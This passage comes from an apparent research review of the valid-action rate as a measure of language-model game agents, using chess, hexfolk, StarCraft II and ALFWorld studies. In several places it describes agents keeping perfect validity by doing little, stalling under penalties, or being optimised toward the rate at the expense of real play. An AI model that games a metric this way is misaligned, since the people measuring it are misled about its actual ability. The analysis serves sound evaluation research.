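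People choosing a commercial service have good reason to count Gemini's zero on TextWorld, because the filter that blocked its requests is part of the service. The zero doesn't measure how well the model plays, though, so a fair comparison of play would leave out TextWorld for every model. Leaving it out only for Gemini would mean comparing averages over different games. The valid-action rate should exclude the blocked requests for either purpose, because the model proposed no action.

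### What a report must state

To interpret a valid-action rate, a reader needs the following information:

- **The test.** Which outputs count as invalid, and whether the harness, the environment or a comparison of states decides.
- **The counts.** The numbers of proposed and valid actions, with malformed and inadmissible ones listed separately. The total should include retries and any outputs that the harness dropped or replaced.
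- **The agent's view.** Whether the agent sees an explanation, a general error message or an unchanged state.
- **The replacement.** What the harness plays after an invalid action, how often it does so, and what a dummy agent scores from the fallback alone.
- **The cost.** Whether an invalid action uses up a step, ends the turn or changes the score, and how many steps the agent can spare.
- **The exclusions.** How many timeouts, failed requests and repeated episodes each agent had, and what rule the researchers applied to them.

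A report on agent A could cover most of this in a few sentences: "The agent gave 100 outputs in eight episodes. The harness could not parse 12 of them and the game rejected 28, so the valid-action rate was 60%. After each invalid output, the agent received an error message and lost one of its 20 steps, and the harness did not substitute another action. A server outage interrupted three requests, which the harness resent from the same state." Publishing the original outputs in a log would also let other researchers recalculate the rate under a different definition.

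## What happens when the rate is raised by design or training

A developer can raise an agent's low valid-action rate in several ways. The harness can list the legal actions, prevent the model from writing anything else, or check each command and send back the faulty ones. The developer can also train the model with a penalty for invalid outputs. Each method can raise the rate a great deal, but the new rate may no longer measure what the old one did. For example, if the fridge is closed and the agent is about to send "take apple from fridge", a harness that allows only legal actions will block the command, and the rate will not reflect the agent's mistake.

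| Method | What happens to the command | What the rate measures afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A list of legal actions | The agent can see that the command is not on the list | How reliably the agent copies an item from the list in the right format |
| Constrained output | The model cannot write it | Nothing about the model, because the rate is 100% by design |
| A checker | The harness returns it with an explanation, and the agent revises it | The model and the checker together |
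| Training with a penalty | The agent becomes less likely to send it, if the penalty covers such commands | The same as before, but now as a target of training |

### A list of legal actions

In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of listing the legal moves by giving models the same 1,000 chess positions with and without the list. They used the chess engine Stockfish to find the three best moves in each position. The table shows how often some of the models gave a legal move and how often they gave one of the best three.

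| Model | Legal, no list | Legal, with list | Best three, no list | Best three, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O3 | 98.0% | 99.6% | 62.0% | 58.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 85.5% | 99.4% | 40.5% | 37.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 90.7% | 99.8% | 36.0% | 39.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.6% | 97.5% | 29.3% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.5% | 100.0% | 23.7% | 32.7% |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 68.4% | 99.6% | 18.2% | 26.1% |
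| Qwen3-8B | 9.8% | 96.2% | 2.1% | 13.4% |
| Random legal moves | – | 100.0% | – | 14.8% |

Giving the models a list of legal moves almost eliminated illegal ones, even for Qwen3-8B, which rarely found a legal move without the list. Its valid-action rate of 96% with the list shows that it could copy a move, but it chose one of the best three moves about as often as a random player would.

Three of the stronger models played slightly worse moves when they were given a list of legal moves. Each drop was about three points, which could be chance, but models also did worse with the list in a test on 1,008 chess puzzles. GPT-4.1 solved 15.9% of the puzzles without the list and 7.2% with it, and Gemini-2.5-Pro solved 19.9% and 14.0%. Liu and colleagues suggest that a list can discourage a model from analysing the position. In their example, Qwen3-235B-A22B picked a move from the list without any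 reasoning, but compared five candidate moves when it had no list.

A list of legal moves also changes how games end. In *ChessArena*, a player that fails to give a legal move after five retries forfeits. In one mode of play, 87 of GPT-4.1's 106 games without the list (82%) ended in a forfeit by one side or the other, compared with 32 of 182 with it (18%). Nearly half of those 182 games were draws.

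A model's failure to produce a legal move probably decided 31.1% of all games. The paper describes this figure as a share of decisive games, but adding it to the 25.2% of games that ended in checkmate gives the 56% that had a winner. If the figure is a share of all games, these forfeits settled about 55% of the decisive ones.

Listing the legal moves reduced illegal moves much more than it reduced formatting errors. With the list, Gemini-2.5-Pro's illegal moves fell from 9.2% to 0.5% of its attempts during games, while attempts with no move in the required format fell only from 38.5% to 31.8%. O3, which played without a list, gave an unreadable answer in 51% of its attempts but was still the highest-rated language model, presumably because it usually recovered on a retry.

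### Constrained output

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next small piece of text. Under constrained output, the software excludes every piece that could not lead to a legal action. An agent that wrongly believes the fridge is open therefore has to choose an action that is legal with the fridge closed, such as "open fridge" or "look", and the log contains no trace of the false belief.

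An older method lets the model write freely and then replaces its text with the most similar permitted action. Wenlong Huang and colleagues used it in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (2022) to turn each step of a model's household plans into an action that a simulator could perform. Their system showed the model each replacement before it wrote the next step. The simulator could execute far more of the resulting plans, but human judges considered fewer of them correct. The closest permitted action may not do what the model described.

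*Legal Is Not Good* (Lucca, 2026) tested constrained output with a new strategy game called hexfolk. Two players expand across an island of 11 by 11 hexagonal cells, collecting stars (the game's currency), buying units and capturing cities. A player wins by taking the enemy's capital or by having the higher score after 30 rounds. The game has no hidden information. Lucca created it in November 2026, so the models cannot have seen its rules in training.

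Lucca pre-registered the study, recording the questions and expected answers before running the games they concerned. Most pairings with a language model consisted of 50 games on 25 maps, with each agent playing from both starting positions. Lucca called one agent better than another only if the 95% Wilson intervals for their win rates did not overlap.

Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B, each played in two versions. The free-text version wrote its own command, and the harness ended its turn if the command was invalid. The constrained version answered with a number from a list of legal actions, and the harness blocked every other answer. Lucca also tested two decision models, which assign a probability to each option instead of writing text. The opponents included a player that chose legal actions at random and a rule-based player that followed a short list of priorities, such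 as capturing cities.

| Agent | Invalid decisions | Wins against the random player | Wins against the rule-based player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, free text | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| Ministral 3B, free text | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, constrained | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Ministral 3B, constrained | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Gemini Decision | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Nimble | 0% | 100% | 40% |

The constrained language models lost most of their games against the random player, which Lucca had expected them to beat. Llama won 5 games, lost 37 and drew 8, while Ministral won 1, lost 47 and drew 2. Four agents in the table made no invalid decisions, but their win rates against the same random opponent ranged from 2% to 100%.

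The constraint improved both models. Constrained Llama beat its free-text version in 41 of 50 games, and constrained Ministral did so in 38. The free-text agents were weak opponents because they lost their turn at almost every decision. Even so, free-text Ministral won ten games against its constrained version.

When the models wrote commands as free text in the games against the random and rule-based players, 75% of Llama's invalid commands and 43% of Ministral's were attempts to train a unit in a city that already had one, although the prompt forbade this. A developer could learn from these errors that the models were failing to apply a particular rule, whereas constrained output leaves no record of the same failure.

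#### Why legal moves were not enough

Lucca replayed the logs and found that the constrained models took very short turns. Not counting "end turn", Llama averaged 0.9 actions per turn and Ministral 0.4, compared with 2.8 for the random player. The models also left more money unspent. The median at the end of a turn was 20 stars for Llama, 32 for Ministral and 6 for the random player. "End turn" is always legal, so an agent can keep a perfect valid-action rate while doing very little.

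This explanation is exploratory, since Lucca arrived at it after seeing the results, and it is incomplete. Qwen 2.5 7B, which Lucca ran on a local computer, took 2.7 actions per turn against the random player, almost as many as its opponent. It won 30% of the 50 games and the random player won 40%, a difference too small to show which player was stronger.

The position of "end turn", which always came last in the list of options, does not seem to explain the short turns. When Lucca shuffled the list before every decision for locally run versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, "end turn" rose from 38% to 40% of Llama's actions against the random player, and from 27% to 47% of Qwen's. Against the same opponent, Llama's win rate rose from 4% to 18% and Qwen's fell from 30% to 22%, but neither change in win rate was large enough to count as a difference under the study's rule.

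When the options were shuffled, the random player was better than Qwen by the study's own rule but not distinguishable from Llama. This control did not cover Ministral. Lucca therefore slightly overstates the result in concluding that the small constrained models lose to random play whatever the order of the options.

In games where the list of legal actions was shuffled, Llama picked the first option 62% of the time, compared with the 22% expected from an even choice. Because the first item in a shuffled list is a random legal action, Llama often played much like the random player. Its valid-action rate of 100% did not show this.

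The two versions of each model differed in more than the constraint. Apparently only the constrained version saw the list of legal actions. It also had to answer with just a number, which left no room to reason first. In the chess positions of Liu and colleagues, banning reasoning hurt some models. Given the list of legal moves, Qwen3-235B-A22B found one of the best three moves 24.9% of the time when it could reason and 17.8% when it could not. GPT-4.1 hardly changed. Because the effect differed between models, it would be useful to test a version of hexfolk that lets them reason before choosing.

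The language models in Lucca's study all had between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The budget didn't cover frontier models, so the results don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would play under the same constraint. Fifty games are enough to detect the large gaps in the table but not small ones, and the agents might rank differently in another game.

Researchers who need constrained output can still measure how well a model follows the rules without constraints. At each state, the harness could also prompt the model for an unconstrained answer and record whether it is legal, but play only the constrained answer.

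### Checkers and fine-tuning

The verifiers in Shen and colleagues' StarCraft II agent check its plans. In one example, DeepSeek-V3 has 175 minerals and plans to train a Stalker for 125 and a Zealot for 100, a total of 225. A second call to the language model reviews the plan and rejects it as too expensive, although it miscalculates the cost as 275 minerals by adding the Stalker's 50 units of gas. It also recommends building a Pylon, which allows a larger army.

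The agent's next set of orders includes a Pylon and a Zealot at 100 minerals each, which is still 25 minerals more than it has. A checker written in ordinary code catches this. A rate calculated from the orders that reach the game would miss both errors. The first review also shows that a language model can be an unreliable checker. The model reached the right verdict despite an arithmetic error, and a similar error could lead it to reject a plan the agent could afford.

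Publishing one valid-action rate for the model's first drafts and another for commands that pass the checker would show how much the checker contributes. The first rate would indicate how the model might perform without help, and the second how often the complete system acts successfully.

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on selected examples, can raise the valid-action rate without changing the harness. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on records of successful play and kept the planner and checkers in place. Each row below covers 60 games.

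| Opponent | Qwen2.5-7B | Valid actions | Games won | Average length of won games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 6 | Before fine-tuning | 47.8% | 55.0% | 812 seconds |
| Level 6 | After fine-tuning | 85.5% | 71.7% | 410 seconds |
| Level 7 | Before fine-tuning | 48.0% | 55.0% | 770 seconds |
| Level 7 | After fine-tuning | 84.6% | 73.3% | 419 seconds |

Across both levels, wins rose from 66 to 87 out of 120, which would be unlikely to happen by chance if the games were independent. But fine-tuning could have improved the model's strategy as well as its orders. The training examples came from 72 won games. Shen and colleagues scored each action by how much measures such as the value of the agent's units and buildings grew over about the next 30 seconds, and kept the actions that scored well. The plans and orders they used for training had all passed the checkers, and they also trained the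 model to check plans.

Another version of the training skipped the scoring and used all the winning games. That model gave valid actions 51.5% of the time and won 41.7% of its games against the level-7 opponent, so training on every win hardly raised validity and may have made play worse. (The paper describes this as a test of 20 games, but a 41.7% win rate is impossible in 20 games.) Choosing examples by their later benefits improved both validity and wins, so the experiment can't show how many of the extra wins came from the higher valid-action rate.

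### Penalties for invalid outputs

In reinforcement learning, an agent practises a task and receives a reward that depends on how well it does. For ALFWorld and WebShop, Chen and colleagues give 10 points for completing the task and zero for failing, and subtract 0.1 for each malformed output. A success with fifty malformed outputs would therefore still score 5 points, more than a failure with none.

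The penalty applies to malformed outputs but not to inadmissible actions, so an agent can try unfamiliar commands without losing points when they are refused. Suppose the 0.1 penalty covered inadmissible actions too, and an agent could either try 20 unfamiliar commands or repeat "look" until it ran out of steps. If all 20 were refused and the task still failed, the agent would score −2, compared with zero for repeating "look". Exploring would score higher on average only if it gave the agent more than a 20% chance of success.

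An inadmissible action can still reduce the reward indirectly by delaying success, because many training methods give less weight to later rewards. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a discount factor of 0.95 per turn. At that rate, one turn of delay reduces the value of a 10-point success by half a point, five times the penalty for a malformed output. If the agent fails anyway, the delay does not reduce the reward.

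The nominal size of a penalty can also be a poor guide to its influence on training. In the method of Chen and colleagues, the agent attempts each task eight times. Part of the training signal for an attempt is the difference between its reward and the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

relative reward = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose all eight attempts fail, and four of them contain one malformed output each. The rewards are 0 and −0.1, which become about +1 and −1 after the division, just as they would for four clean successes and four clean failures. The 0.1 penalty can therefore affect this part of the signal as strongly as the 10-point reward when no attempt succeeds. Once some attempts succeed, the penalty matters much less. Four successes with ten malformed outputs each would earn 9 points each, and the agent would still learn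 to favour them over four clean failures.

#### Do penalised agents play safe?

An agent penalized for invalid actions might learn to repeat valid but useless ones, such as "look". In ALFWorld, agents that Dupty and colleagues trained with GiGPO took few invalid actions but repeated themselves a lot. This alone doesn't show that a penalty caused the repetition, because the agents could have lost track of what to do.

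The ALFWorld results of Chen and colleagues give some evidence against widespread stalling. All their training runs penalized malformed outputs, and the agents took fewer actions as training went on and success rose. Halfway through training, the agent trained with their own method solved 80.7% of 140 tasks and took 20.4 actions on average, including failed attempts. Agents that stalled would reach the step limit and raise this average. However, one success in this reward outweighs almost a hundred malformed outputs, and the result might not hold for a larger penalty or one that covered inadmissible actions.

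To test directly whether penalizing invalid actions encourages an agent to take ineffective actions or repeat itself, researchers could train the same agent three times: with no penalty, with a penalty for malformed outputs, and with a penalty for all invalid actions. They could then compare how often each version did either.

### The rate as a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. The training experiments in *ChessArena* show how this could happen with the valid-action rate. Liu and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B on chess discussions and examples of good moves, then used reinforcement learning and compared different rewards.

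The main reward gave 0.1 points for the correct format, 0.3 for a legal move and 0.6 for one of the best three moves, so a poor legal move earned 0.4 out of 1. An alternative reward scored each legal move by rank, from zero for the worst to almost 1 for the best, and added 0.1 for the format.

| Stage of training | Legal, no list | Best three, no list | Legal, with list | Best three, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
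| Original model | 9.8% | 2.1% | 96.2% | 13.4% |
| After learning from examples | 66.3% | 13.3% | 96.9% | 23.4% |
| Then the main reward | 87.6% | 20.2% | 92.9% | 40.2% |
| Or the reward by rank | 84.0% | 10.8% | 90.3% | 12.7% |

Without the list, both rewards raised the share of legal moves by about 20 points. But the model trained by rank found one of the best three moves only about half as often as the other model, and less often than the random player. The share of legal moves alone would not reveal this difference. The reward may not fully explain it, because the rank experiment used 10,000 training positions and the main one used 56,000.

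With the list, the main reward lowered the share of legal moves from 96.9% to 92.9% but raised the share of moves among the best three from 23.4% to 40.2%. A developer who chose between these two stages by valid-action rate would have picked the weaker player.

When Liu and colleagues took legality out of the reward and rewarded only the best three moves, training quickly collapsed, probably because the model earned rewards too rarely to learn from them. Rewarding legal moves and good moves, but not correct formatting, gave no steady improvement. Small rewards for validity can therefore help a model learn, as long as most of the reward depends on playing well.

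Full games are a harder test of whether the higher rate carries over to new conditions. With the list, the model trained with the main reward won 7 of its 16 games by checkmate and drew the other 9. Without the list, all 16 games ended in forfeits. The model forfeited 9 of them, after an average of six moves, and its opponents forfeited the other 7.
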